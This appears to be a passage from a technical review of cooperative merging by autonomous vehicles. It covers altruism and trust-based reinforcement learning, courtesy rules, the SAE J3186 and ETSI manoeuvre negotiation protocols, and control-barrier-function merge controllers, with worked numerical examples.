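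Wang and colleagues' model also shows that moving over is not always helpful. They fitted its constants to 415 simulated traffic mixes. If one-sixth of the surrounding traffic is entering and the rest is split evenly between leaving and through traffic, the constants imply that 35% of drivers bypass when selfish, although 28% would be best, because vehicles moving into the next lane get in the way of those trying to leave it. If 60% of the surrounding traffic is entering and 20% is leaving, selfish drivers bypass slightly too little, at 51% instead of 55%. An AV that always moved over would therefore do harm at some ramps. Wang and colleagues caution that the costs in their model suit free-flowing traffic and may not describe queues, where vehicle 2 most needs help.

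Research on route choice gives another reason for care. Brown (2020) proved in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* that a mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic can cause more congestion than selfish traffic alone. The worst-case harm is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) looked for conditions that guarantee altruists will help. In the ramp model, altruists with accurate estimates never increase the total delay if selfish drivers bypass too little to begin with.

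### An angle for concern about others

Average flows leave out what happens to a vehicle 2 that finds no gap at all. To study that, researchers simulate individual vehicles and build concern for others into the reward. Many use social value orientation (SVO), a measure from social psychology of how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* lists a 2019 study by Schwarting that used it in game models of motorway driving. SVO is an angle $\phi$, and the vehicle's total reward is

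$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\phi + r_{\text{others}}\sin\phi$$

An angle of 0° is pure selfishness, 45° weighs both parts equally, and 90° ignores the vehicle's own reward.

The choice of which vehicles count as "others" can matter more than the angle. Suppose a slowdown delays vehicle 3 by 1.4 seconds and saves ten seconds for vehicle 2. If vehicle 3 counts only vehicle 2, it should help at any angle above 8°, which represents a very small concern for others. If it also counts ten vehicles close behind it, which lose 1.4 seconds each, the others lose 4 seconds in total, and vehicle 3 should not help at any angle from 0° to 90°.

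### The merging experiments of 2021

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, divided concern for others into two parts. "Cooperation" is an AV's concern for other AVs, and "sympathy" is its concern for human drivers. A second angle $\theta$ sets the balance:

$$R = r_{\text{own}}\cos\phi + \sin\phi\,\left(R_{\text{AV}}\sin\theta + R_{\text{human}}\cos\theta\right)$$

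At $\theta = 90°$ an AV gives weight only to other AVs, and at 45° it weighs other AVs and human drivers equally. Nearby human drivers count for more than distant ones. An AV also receives a bonus when the merging vehicle completes the merge, if that vehicle belongs to a group the AV gives weight to.

Each simulated episode lasted 18 seconds and put four AVs among 20 human-driven vehicles. The AVs shared their observations but not their planned actions. The starting positions were chosen so that no single AV could make enough room for the merging vehicle. If that vehicle found no gap, it hit a barrier at the end of the ramp. After 15,000 training episodes, the researchers tested the AVs on 2,000 new ones. A companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), repeated the comparison with a different neural network. The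 table combines the results from both papers.

| AVs on the mainline | A human driver merges | An AV merges |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Most merges fail | More than a third fail in one paper, more than half in the other |
| Care about AVs only | Most merges fail | Almost all succeed |
| Care about AVs and human drivers | 12.2% fail; 12.8% of episodes have a crash | Almost all succeed, with slightly better safety |
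| Only one AV cares about both | 74.4% fail; 74.5% of episodes have a crash | Not tested |

In one successful merge, the AVs carried out a sequence of manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. One AV slowed down, moved left to make room, and moved back right when a slower human driver blocked its new lane. The AVs ahead of the gap accelerated.

The results show that AVs can learn to help when they are rewarded for it, but are weaker evidence that a general concern for others produces good merges. Toghi and colleagues report that the bonus for a successful merge had about ten times the effect of the other parts of the reward, so it dominated training. AVs whose reward counted only other AVs received no bonus when a human driver merged, which probably explains most of their failures.

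Both papers found the fewest crashes and failures at a level of altruism between selfishness and self-sacrifice. A strongly sympathetic AV slowed down and held back the vehicles behind it until the merge was complete, while a mildly sympathetic one braked briefly and then accelerated past the merging vehicle, which still merged successfully. Toghi and colleagues had expected very altruistic AVs to have trouble learning basic driving.

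The researchers also considered whether the helper moves the delay to everyone behind it. Both AVs and human drivers travelled further on average with sympathetic AVs than with selfish ones. But most merges among selfish AVs ended in a crash, which cut the distance travelled. The episodes were also far too short to show a stop-and-go wave, which takes minutes to develop. An earlier paper by the same group, *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), has the same difficulty with distance, since the merging vehicle travelled about twice as far among altruistic AVs largely because it was able to merge.

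The choice of neural network also mattered a great deal. In the companion paper's tests, the crash rates of four networks ranged from 4.8% to 78.9% on starting positions much more varied than those in training.

### Trust that depends on behaviour

The AVs of 2021 had a fixed concern for others, whatever those others did. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, made it depend on experience. Each AV keeps a level of trust $T$ between 0 and 1 for every neighbour, starting at 0.5. After each interaction, it records $\delta = 1$ if the neighbour's action helped it towards its own goal and $\delta = 0$ if not. With the researchers' settings, trust and the weight $\lambda$ on other vehicles' rewards are

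$$T_{\text{new}} = 0.4\,T + 0.6\,\delta, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{T - 0.4}{0.6}\right)$$

The AV's reward is $(1-\lambda)$ times its own plus $\lambda$ times an average of its neighbours' rewards, in which trusted neighbours count for more.

With these settings, the AV in effect copies its neighbour's last move. A stranger begins with a weight of 0.17. One helpful action raises trust to 0.8 and the weight to 0.67. One unhelpful action then cuts trust to 0.32 and the weight to zero. Even a neighbour with a perfect record drops to a weight of zero after one unhelpful action, and a neighbour with no trust returns to a weight of 0.33 after one helpful action.

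Pan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated motorway with two lanes and a ramp. In their busiest traffic, with only AVs on the road, the collision rate was 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for vehicles that followed fixed rules and 4% for AVs that learned without cooperating. Average travel time fell from 780 seconds with fixed rules to 700 seconds. When the AV share suddenly dropped from 70% to 30%, traffic recovered in 410 seconds, half as long as with the AVs that learned without cooperating.

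However, even the busiest traffic was light. At 900 vehicles an hour, with 80% on the mainline, each mainline lane carried one vehicle every 10 seconds, compared with one every 1.4 seconds in the running example. Fixed rules produced collisions in 10.5% of merges when every driver was human, which is implausibly high for traffic that light. The comparison between methods may hold elsewhere, but the rates are a poor guide to real motorways.

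Trust also has little time to develop at a merge. Vehicle 3 has usually not encountered vehicle 2 before and has received no help from it, so vehicle 3 would have to base its decision on its starting level of trust. The method suits vehicles that travel together for a while better than those that meet once at a ramp.

Concern for others can help AVs learn which routes to choose, even without trust. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) simulated AVs choosing between two roads. The AVs reached the best outcome sooner when each one's reward included its effect on the others.

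### Courtesy rules drawn from ethics

A designer can also write the rule for helping directly. Jiang, Xie and Evans (2023), in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV) considering courtesy, ethics*, compared five rules for a vehicle in the position of vehicle 3 that is asked to let another vehicle in. All five use the speeds of vehicles 2 and 3 before and after the merge. Two also need a courtesy level, which sets a limit of 6.6 m/s when the level is 0.2 and the top speed is 33 m/s.

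The table applies the rules to two cases in which vehicle 3 starts at 25 m/s, vehicle 2 starts at 12 m/s, and the average speed on the road is 22 m/s. Both vehicles end up at 20 m/s in case A and at 17 m/s in case B.

| Rule | Vehicle 3 makes room if | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | its own loss of speed is below the limit | Yes | No |
| Altruism | vehicle 2's gain in speed is below the limit | No | Yes |
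| Local utilitarianism | vehicle 2 gains more speed than vehicle 3 loses | Yes | No |
| Local maximin | the slower of the two speeds rises | Yes | Yes |
| Local egalitarianism | the two speeds move closer to the road's average (by the sum of squared differences) | Yes | Yes |

The rule called altruism is odd because it rejects vehicle 2 when the merge would help that vehicle most. Its poor results against egoism are therefore not evidence against altruism in the ordinary sense.

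The researchers simulated connected AVs on a road with three weaving sections and a work zone, in light, moderate and heavy traffic. They measured fairness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For $n$ speeds with an average of $\bar{v}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |v_i - v_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{v}}$$

A coefficient of 0 means that all speeds are equal. One version used every vehicle's speed at every moment, while the other used only three average speeds, for vehicles that were yielding, changing lanes or doing neither. If these averages were 20, 15 and 25 m/s, the coefficient would be 0.11.

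Local utilitarianism was the best rule for speed, safety and fairness. Rules that made traffic faster were usually also fairer, since the least fair outcome was a queue of vehicles that no other vehicle let in. Egalitarianism worked in light and moderate traffic but failed in heavy traffic, where it was the least fair rule. Suppose the average speed has dropped to 5 m/s, vehicle 3 is moving at 10 m/s, and vehicle 2 could go from 2 to 10 m/s without slowing vehicle 3 down. Both would then be well above the average, so egalitarianism requires vehicle 3 to refuse. Refusals lower the average further, which leads to more refusals.

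Under egoism and altruism, average speed rose with the courtesy level. When all vehicles were more courteous, even those that were yielding moved faster in heavy traffic, though they moved more slowly in light traffic. On a crowded road, a courteous vehicle can therefore gain at least as much as it loses by yielding, but only if others are courteous too. A single vehicle that is not courteous still benefits from the smoother traffic. A very small amount of courtesy was also less safe than none, as the braking that vehicle 3 needed to avoid a collision was hardest at a courtesy level of 0.04.

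### Objections

Passengers may not want a car that always gives way. Jiang and colleagues mention a man whose Tesla drove him to hospital while he had a blood clot in his lungs, and other passengers might pay to arrive sooner. But giving way adds little time to most trips. An AV that slows down for a merging vehicle at ten ramps loses about 14 seconds, and an exception for emergencies would delay other traffic very little.

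Letting every passenger choose a courtesy level is riskier. Jiang and colleagues simulated mixed levels based on a survey that asked 182 people how far a car should put its passenger's safety ahead of pedestrians'. In one or two runs out of ten, traffic broke down and no vehicle yielded, even though the average level was well above the level that worked when all vehicles shared it. A few discourteous vehicles let a queue form, and then even courteous vehicles would not slow down enough to yield to a nearly stationary vehicle. The survey was about life and death rather than seconds of delay, so it is a poor guide to the levels passengers would choose. Still, the result favours a common minimum over a free choice.

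Human drivers may also learn that AVs give way, and start pushing in front of them. The simulations by Toghi and Pan and their colleagues cannot show how serious this would be, because their human drivers follow fixed rules and never learn. In the stay-or-bypass model, selfish drivers cancel out the altruists' efforts just by taking the quicker lane, without trying to exploit them.

Trust offers some protection, since an AV stops helping a driver who has just taken advantage of it. But one helpful action restores much of the AV's concern for that driver, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that deceptive vehicles could exploit this. Refusing to help can also be dangerous if vehicle 2 is running out of road. A limit on the speed an AV will give up, as in the egoism rule, is cruder but harder to manipulate, because it caps the loss from each encounter whatever the other driver does.

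The last objection is that the same vehicles may always bear the burden of helping. At a work zone, total travel time may be lowest when the open lane always yields to the closed one. On a long motorway, a driver who joins once and then passes nine more ramps may receive help once and give it nine times. The Gini coefficients that Jiang and colleagues used would not show this imbalance, because one pools all speeds regardless of vehicle and the other compares activities rather than lanes or drivers.

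Jiang and colleagues suggest that AVs could earn credits by yielding and spend them when they need room themselves. An AV could also become less likely to yield the more often it has done so on the same trip. Credits would spread the burden of yielding, but they would also let a vehicle cheat by slowing down on purpose to open an attractive gap and sell it. Jiang and colleagues propose charging that vehicle for the delay it causes, though they admit this would not be easy. It would be simpler to limit the delay to each group of vehicles, which requires measuring each group's delay separately. The vehicles already in the next lane should count as one group, because they lose time when vehicle 1 moves over and have no part in the decision.

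## Agreeing on a manoeuvre by radio

A cooperative vehicle has to find out which vehicle needs help and whether another is already helping. Connected AVs can find out both by radio. Vehicle 2 sends its request to one particular vehicle, so vehicles 1 and 3 don't have to guess what the other will do, as they must without messages.

The American standard for such requests is SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), or SAE J3186. In Europe, the telecommunications standards body ETSI is preparing a similar service, and its *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) sets out the plans. In SAE J3186, the vehicle that makes a request is the "host vehicle" and the one that receives it is the "remote vehicle". ETSI calls them the "subject vehicle" and the "target vehicle". In the running example,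 vehicle 2 is the host vehicle and vehicle 3 is the remote vehicle.

### A negotiation step by step

SAE J3186 leaves many details to implementers. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete version for simulated lane changes. Vehicle 2 could ask for room to merge in the same way.

Before any vehicle makes a request, each connected AV broadcasts the path it plans to follow over the next few seconds. It sends a new Intent message when its plan changes significantly, and at least once a second. Vehicle 2 compares its own plan with those it receives. It makes a request only if it cannot enter the lane comfortably on its own but could if vehicle 3 slowed down by a set amount. "Comfortably" means that neither vehicle would then have to brake at 3 m/s² or more. Neither vehicle must be in another negotiation.

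| Message | Sender | Interval | The sender stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Every connected AV not in a negotiation | 1 s at most | It enters a negotiation |
| Request | Vehicle 2 | 0.1 s | Vehicle 3 accepts, or 1 s has passed since the negotiation began |
| Response | Vehicle 3 | 0.1 s | Vehicle 2 confirms, or the same 1 s has passed |
| Confirmation | Vehicle 2 | 0.1 s | It has merged, vehicle 3 drops out, or time runs out |
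| Execution Status | Vehicle 3 | 0.1 s | Vehicle 2 stops confirming, or time runs out |
| Cancellation | Vehicle 2 | 0.1 s | Vehicle 3 sends a new Intent, or time runs out |

Vehicle 3 starts to brake when it receives the first Confirmation. If no message is lost, this happens about 0.2 seconds after the first Request. Vehicle 2 must plan to finish within 5 seconds of starting the negotiation, because the vehicles predict traffic only that far ahead. A margin of 3 seconds allows for delays, so the whole process lasts 8 seconds at most.

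Vehicle 3 refuses by keeping to its plan. It sends its next Intent within 0.1 seconds, though it could otherwise wait up to a second, so vehicle 2 receives the answer quickly. ETSI also provides for an explicit refusal. Vehicle 2 then has to give way as usual.

Losing a single message has little effect, because the sender repeats it a tenth of a second later. If no Request gets through, vehicle 3 drives on as before and vehicle 2 gives up after one second. If vehicle 3 accepts but none of its Responses arrive, both vehicles drop the attempt at the same moment, because every message in the negotiation includes its starting time. A lost Confirmation causes more trouble, because vehicle 2 treats the agreement as settled while vehicle 3 is still waiting and has not begun to brake. Vehicle 3 keeps repeating its Response, and the next Confirmation normally resolves the mismatch. If contact breaks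 off during the manoeuvre, each vehicle continues until time runs out.

None of these failures should cause a collision by itself, because vehicle 2 enters the lane only once the gap is long enough. ETSI expects vehicle 2 to check the gap with its own sensors. Failed negotiations were also very rare in the simulations. On real roads, however, vehicles change their radio identifiers from time to time for security. If vehicle 3 did so halfway through a manoeuvre, vehicle 2 could lose track of it, so ETSI wants special rules for identifiers during a manoeuvre.

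### When to ask

In the simulations, the remote vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed until the manoeuvre ends. It falls back 1 m in the first second and 2 m in every second after that, so after $t$ seconds it has opened an extra

$$\Delta s = 1 + 2\,(t - 1) \text{ metres}$$

At this rate, vehicle 3 opens a gap of 9 m in 5 seconds and 15 m in 8 seconds, which leaves no time for negotiation. If the vehicles take the full second to agree, vehicle 3 opens only 13 m within the 8-second limit. The running example requires 35 m, which would take 18 seconds.

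The simulated vehicles manage with less because they accept much shorter gaps. In another study by the same group, a typical car follows the Intelligent Driver Model with a desired time gap of 0.8 seconds and a desired speed of 120 km/h. At 25 m/s, that car could enter 13.5 m behind another vehicle without braking at 3 m/s². If it also left 13.5 m behind it, it would need a gap of 32 m, only 2 m more than the gap between vehicles 1 and 3. The procedure therefore suits only a tight merge, after which the vehicles spread out again.

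To get the full gap, vehicle 2 would have to send its request 18 or 19 seconds ahead. At 25 m/s it covers up to 475 m in that time, so on a ramp with a 200 m acceleration lane, it would have to send the request as much as 275 m before the lane begins. Radio may reach that far, but vehicle 2 can hardly predict so early which vehicle will be beside it. If its estimate of either vehicle's average speed is off by 1 m/s, its prediction of their relative position will be off by 18 m after 18 seconds. That is about half the distance from one mainline vehicle to the next, so vehicle 2 could easily send the request to the wrong one.

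Asking for a larger slowdown is more practical. To open 35 m in the 7 seconds that remain after a slow negotiation, vehicle 3 would have to slow by 6.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s. At 2 m/s², it would brake for a little over 3 seconds, and the vehicles behind would have to slow more sharply too. The alternative is a longer time limit. The message format ETSI has sketched allows planned paths about 30 seconds long, although plans that far ahead are less likely to hold.

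Vehicle 2 can also ask a vehicle further back to make room. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) let the host consider up to four vehicles in the target lane. If the nearest one behind it could not make room with the standard slowdown, perhaps because it was approaching too fast, the host checked the next. The second vehicle received 20–30% of the requests, the third about 0.5% and the fourth none. Considering the second vehicle clearly increased the number of successful lane changes, while the success rate stayed about the same.

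Requests to the second vehicle went out significantly earlier, since the gap it opens must first catch up with the host. The researchers attribute the lack of requests to more distant vehicles to the small speed difference between lanes, which keeps most gaps from reaching the host within 5 seconds. A ramp vehicle is often much slower than mainline traffic. If vehicle 2 drives at 15 m/s and the mainline traffic at 25 m/s, the space behind vehicle 3 reaches vehicle 2 in about 3.5 seconds, so the second vehicle back may be a better choice at a ramp than in these simulations.

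### Ending an attempt that will not succeed

Traffic can change after two vehicles have agreed. Without cancellation, vehicle 3 may keep driving slowly for a merge that will no longer happen. SAE J3186 allows cancellation but lets implementers decide when and how to do it. *When Cooperation Should End* proposes that the host cancel as soon as it no longer has a reason to change lanes. The host keeps to its planned motion, while the remote vehicle stops making room and confirms with an Intent within 0.1 seconds.

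The researchers tested the rule on a simulated motorway 5 km long, with three lanes in each direction and no ramp. Vehicles that reached one end reappeared at the other. One vehicle in five was a truck, and desired speeds averaged 120 km/h for cars and 80 km/h for trucks. Traffic ranged from 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. The researchers ran 20 simulations of 200 seconds for each setting.

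With cancellation, unsuccessful attempts lasted half as long on average. Vehicles started 20–30% more attempts at medium and high densities, but the number that succeeded rose by only 5–7% at densities of 20 to 35 vehicles per kilometre per lane. The number of attempts that failed without being cancelled fell to about a third of its previous level, but there were more cancellations than there had been failures before cancellation was introduced.

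Suppose that 79 of 100 attempts succeed without cancellation, the rate the group had found earlier at 25 vehicles per kilometre per lane. With cancellation, 25% more attempts and 6% more successes mean that 84 of 125 succeed and 41 do not, compared with 21 before. Each of the 41 lasts half as long, so vehicles spend about as much time on unsuccessful attempts as they did without cancellation. However, there are nearly twice as many of these attempts, and in many the remote vehicle will already have braked. The researchers counted attempts but did not measure the delay to traffic behind, so it is unclear whether the extra successes are worth the extra braking. They agree that the rules for starting and cancelling need work.

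Part of the gain may also come from another rule in the simulation. To keep negotiations from disturbing each other, no vehicle could start one within 500 m of a vehicle already taking part in another. At 25 vehicles per kilometre per lane, one active pair therefore blocks about 75 vehicles on its side of the motorway, and ending a hopeless attempt early frees them. Cancellation might matter less under a less restrictive rule. At a ramp, the 500 m rule would allow only one negotiated merge at a time, so if each took the full 8 seconds, at most 450 vehicles an hour could merge this way.

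The cancellation rule does not suit a merge. A driver on an open motorway may no longer want to change lanes when traffic ahead speeds up, but vehicle 2 has to leave a lane that is about to end. It would need other reasons to cancel, such as finding another gap or no longer being able to reach the one vehicle 3 is opening.

### How much depends on prediction

The cancellation study also assumed that vehicles could predict traffic almost perfectly. Each vehicle calculated the movements of others within 500 m using the same driving rules that moved them in the simulator. Real vehicles cannot know one another's behaviour this precisely.

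*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) compares this assumption with a simple forecast in which nearby vehicles keep their current speed. The share of negotiated lane changes that succeeded was as follows.

| Traffic per lane | Constant-speed forecast | Near-perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles/km | 57% | 85% |
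| 25 vehicles/km | 41% | 79% |
| 15 vehicles/km, obstacle in the right lane | 55% | 85% |
| 25 vehicles/km, obstacle in the right lane | 47% | 79% |

Most failures occurred because traffic did not develop as expected. The right-hand column, which the researchers present as the benefit of sharing intents, is closer to an upper limit. An actual Intent message contains only the sender's current plan, which can change a moment later, and human-driven vehicles without radios send nothing. A real system's results would probably fall between the two columns. Even so, sharing intents is optional in SAE J3186. Without shared intents, vehicle 2 would have to rely on the position and speed that connected vehicles already broadcast, and in dense traffic more than half of its requests might fail.

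### Asking a vehicle to change lanes

A courtesy lane change may require the consent of two vehicles, rather than the one needed for a slowdown, because vehicle 1 also needs room in the lane it enters. In ETSI's plans, a vehicle that receives a request may refuse, slow down or move over. To move over when the next lane is full, it opens its own negotiation with a vehicle there, and none of the three starts the manoeuvre until all have agreed. Correa, Alms and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving* that one request can set off a cascade of others in this way.

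The second negotiation uses some of the time available for the first. If each takes a full second, 6 of the 8 seconds remain, and a vehicle in the next lane can open a gap by 11 m with the standard slowdown. Vehicle 1 needs 65 m, so that lane must already have a gap of about 54 m. The simulated procedure would not allow the second negotiation, because vehicle 1 is already taking part in one and the two negotiations are less than 500 m apart. To allow courtesy lane changes, a designer would have to treat the linked requests as a single negotiation.

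The two manoeuvres also have different consequences if something goes wrong. Vehicle 3 can stop braking at any moment, and even an unfinished slowdown leaves vehicle 2 some extra room. Vehicle 1 makes no room until it has left the lane, and once it has started to cross the line, turning back may be more dangerous than carrying on. Vehicle 1 should therefore check more before it accepts.

*FORESEE* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do part of that check. It is designed for ordinary lane changes, but a vehicle could apply the same tests to a request. The older rule, MOBIL, considers only the immediate neighbours. A vehicle using FORESEE collects the speeds of all connected vehicles up to 500 m ahead and takes the slowest in each lane as that lane's speed, since everyone behind will soon have to slow to it. If vehicle 1 had an open gap beside it but a truck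 was moving slowly 400 m ahead, it would learn about the truck before agreeing to move.

Where traffic drives on the right, FORESEE lets a vehicle move left only if the speeds of the two lanes differ by more than 0.5 m/s and its own desired speed $v_0$ is high enough compared with the speed of its present lane:

$$v_0 > 1.3\,v_{\text{lane}} + 0.5$$

A second test requires that neither the vehicle changing lanes nor its new follower has to brake harder than 3 m/s². If a lane change passes the first test but fails the second, the researchers call it "wanted but not possible", and the vehicle should then ask others for room.

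If its lane is moving at 25 m/s, vehicle 1 would have reason to move left only if its desired speed were above 33 m/s (119 km/h) and the next lane had a different speed. In the running example both lanes move equally fast, so it would stay in its lane. FORESEE does not take vehicle 2's needs into account. To move over as a courtesy, vehicle 1 would have to skip the first test and apply only the second, perhaps with a limit on how much slower the next lane may be.

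The result can be different for vehicle 3. Suppose vehicle 2 announces that it will enter at 20 m/s, and vehicle 3 counts it as already in the lane. The lane speed then drops to 20 m/s, and the desired speed needed for a move to the left drops to 26.5 m/s. Every car in the FORESEE simulations had a higher desired speed than that, but almost none of the trucks did. A car in vehicle 3's position would therefore benefit from moving left if that lane was faster, and vehicle 2 would get room to merge without having to request it.

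FORESEE's own results suggest that looking further ahead helps when a lane is blocked, a situation similar to a lane drop. With a stationary obstacle in the right lane, 4 to 6 times fewer vehicles got stuck than with MOBIL, and average speeds were 8–10% higher at densities up to 30 vehicles per kilometre per lane. Vehicles using FORESEE changed lanes well before they reached the queue. In the heaviest traffic on the open road, the two models gave similar speeds because there were few gaps to move into.

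Vehicles may also compete for the same space. If vehicle 3 opens a gap, a vehicle from the far side could move into it before vehicle 2 does. ETSI describes a similar case at a closed lane, in which the helping vehicle accepts the request of the vehicle whose lane is ending and refuses the other. To compare such requests, vehicles can attach a cost between −1 and 1 to each path they propose. A cost of −1 marks the best possible path for the vehicle, and 1 marks the greatest effort it would make for another vehicle. Each manufacturer would calculate these costs by its own formula, so they show how strongly a vehicle prefers one path to another but do not measure need on a common scale.

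ETSI also lets a helper start the exchange by offering a path it is prepared to take. If vehicles 1 and 3 both made offers, vehicle 2 could accept the less demanding one.

### The European standard and tests on real vehicles

Europe does not yet have a finished standard. When Correa and colleagues described ETSI's work, it was in its early stages. Under the leading proposal, vehicles would broadcast both a planned path and a desired one, and a vehicle with the right of way would accept a request by changing its planned path. ETSI completed its preparatory study in April 2024, and a draft of the standard, TS 103 561, followed by January 2025. In June 2026, *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* still described the standard as in preparation. Path sharing is further along, since ETSI has decided that vehicles may include their future path in the position messages they already broadcast, about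 once a second.

The American and European versions also need reconciling. ETSI's preparatory study describes a manoeuvre by the path a vehicle will follow. SAE J3186 also allows a vehicle to reserve a box-shaped area of road, either at a fixed position or between other vehicles. A reservation such as "the space behind vehicle 1" still makes sense if the traffic slows down, whereas a path with fixed times may need revising.

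In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026) tested a negotiated slowdown with real vehicles. They equipped a prototype car with a radio and an SAE level 3 motorway system, which drives by itself but may require the driver to take over. On a proving ground, a second vehicle sent a request to cut in. The prototype slowed down to open a gap, the two vehicles exchanged further messages to agree on timing and paths, and the second vehicle moved in ahead. The test used the message type from ETSI's unfinished standard and showed that an automated driving system can act on such requests in real time. It involved only two vehicles, both cooperating, so it did not show how the procedure would work on a busy ramp, where several vehicles may need the same gap and many vehicles have no radio.

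## Merging by fixed control rules

Vehicles 2 and 3 must each choose an acceleration several times a second, whether or not they have agreed who goes first. An engineer can derive that choice from equations, without training a model. Many such designs use control barrier functions to keep vehicles a safe distance apart, and some also use them to decide the merging order.

### Control barrier functions

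A control barrier function is a quantity $h$ that stays positive while the vehicles are safe and reaches zero at the limit of safety. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied the idea to a car that follows another. If vehicle 3 follows vehicle 2 at a gap of $s$ metres and must keep a time gap of $T$ seconds, then

$$h = s - T v_3$$

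The controller limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\lambda h$$

The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when there is plenty of spare room, but does not let it fall when it is zero. If the condition holds at every moment, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\lambda t}$ and never becomes negative. Some earlier versions of the condition never let $h$ fall, which would have stopped vehicle 3 from closing up on a vehicle far ahead.

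The gap changes at the rate $v_2 - v_3$, and the required gap changes at $T$ times vehicle 3's acceleration $a_3$. The condition therefore becomes a limit on that acceleration:

$$a_3 \leq \frac{v_2 - v_3 + \lambda h}{T}$$

Suppose $T$ is 1.2 seconds, $\lambda$ is 0.3 per second, the gap is 35 m and vehicle 3 drives at 25 m/s. The required gap is 30 m, so $h$ is 5 m. If vehicle 2 also drives at 25 m/s, vehicle 3 may accelerate at up to 1.25 m/s². If vehicle 2 drives at 23 m/s, the limit is −0.42 m/s², so vehicle 3 must already brake gently. A larger $\lambda$ postpones the braking: with $\lambda$ at 0.5 per second and vehicle 2 still at 23 m/s, vehicle 3 could accelerate at up to 0.42 m/s².

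An ordinary speed controller calculates a candidate acceleration, and the vehicle's computer finds the closest one that satisfies every barrier condition. Finding it means solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds. The vehicle gives up its desired speed whenever that speed conflicts with the safe distance.

Before a merge, the two vehicles are in different lanes and may be almost level. In the running example, vehicle 2 is only 12.5 m ahead of vehicle 3, so $h$ would start at −17.5 m, where the guarantee does not apply. Xu, Xiao and Cassandras (2022), in *Feasibility Guaranteed Traffic Merging Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, avoid this by letting the required time gap grow from zero, where vehicles enter a control zone, to its full value at the merging point. If the zone is $L$ metres long and vehicle 3 has covered $x$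 of them, the limit becomes

$$a_3 \leq \frac{v_2 - v_3 - T v_3^2/L + \lambda h}{T x/L}$$

After the first 100 m of a 400 m zone, vehicle 3 needs a time gap of 0.3 seconds, which is 7.5 m at 25 m/s. Its actual gap is 12.5 m, so $h$ is 5 m. Even if vehicle 2 is travelling at the same speed, vehicle 3 must brake at 1.25 m/s² or harder, because the required gap grows by almost 2 m every second.

### First in, first out

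*Decentralized On-Ramp Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses growing time gaps of this kind where a ramp joins a single mainline lane. The local coordinator numbers every vehicle that enters a 400 m zone, including human-driven ones, which roadside units track. Each AV must keep a safe distance from both the vehicle ahead in its lane and the vehicle numbered just before it. Every 0.1 seconds, the AV calculates the wheel force that keeps these distances while bringing its speed towards 30 m/s and using little energy. It assumes that human drivers hold their speed for that tenth of a second, then measures again.

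In one simulation, an AV entered on the ramp at 10 m/s, and another entered on the mainline just afterwards at 19 m/s. Because the ramp vehicle entered first, the mainline vehicle had to follow it. The mainline vehicle braked at its comfort limit for 0.2 seconds and then more gently, while the ramp vehicle accelerated as hard as it could. The fixed order prevented the ramp vehicle from merging behind the faster one instead.

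The fixed merging point delayed the merge further. After about 12 seconds, both gaps were long enough and the speeds were nearly equal, but the ramp vehicle could not merge until it had covered the full 400 m. The growing time gaps made both AVs slow down again, and the merge took place after 20.9 seconds.

The researchers also simulated 30 vehicles. With human drivers only, the average travel time through the zone was 23.4 seconds. Three AVs on the ramp cut this to 22.4 seconds, and three more behind them on the mainline cut it to 21.6. Battery use fell by 46% with the first three AVs and by 23% with all six, when traffic was faster. These tests compare AVs with human drivers, so they do not show whether another merging order would have been better.

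A fixed order also needs a coordinator. Deshpande and Jankovic (2025) explain in *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* that a tiny change in position can reverse the order and abruptly change the required acceleration. If each vehicle worked out the order itself, two that were almost level could disagree. The Southwest Research Institute, where both researchers work, adds that first-in, first-out merging may need a radio range of 300 m or more, and that each vehicle may brake a little later and harder than the one ahead.

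Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Merging control in mixed traffic with safety guarantees*, argue that fixed orders fail in mixed traffic because human drivers do not know their place in the merging order. Their coordinator starts with the vehicle nearest the merging point and rearranges the order so that an AV merges only ahead of another AV, or where no other vehicle is close behind. In their simulations, this worked better than always sending the nearest vehicle first, whatever the share of AVs.

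Under this rule, vehicle 2 could not enter just ahead of a human-driven vehicle 3. In the running example, a mainline vehicle passes every 1.4 seconds, so if one in ten is automated, an AV passes about every 14 seconds. Vehicle 2 covers a 200 m acceleration lane in 8 seconds, so the coordinator would have to match vehicle 2 with an AV well before it reached that lane.

### Merging without a set order

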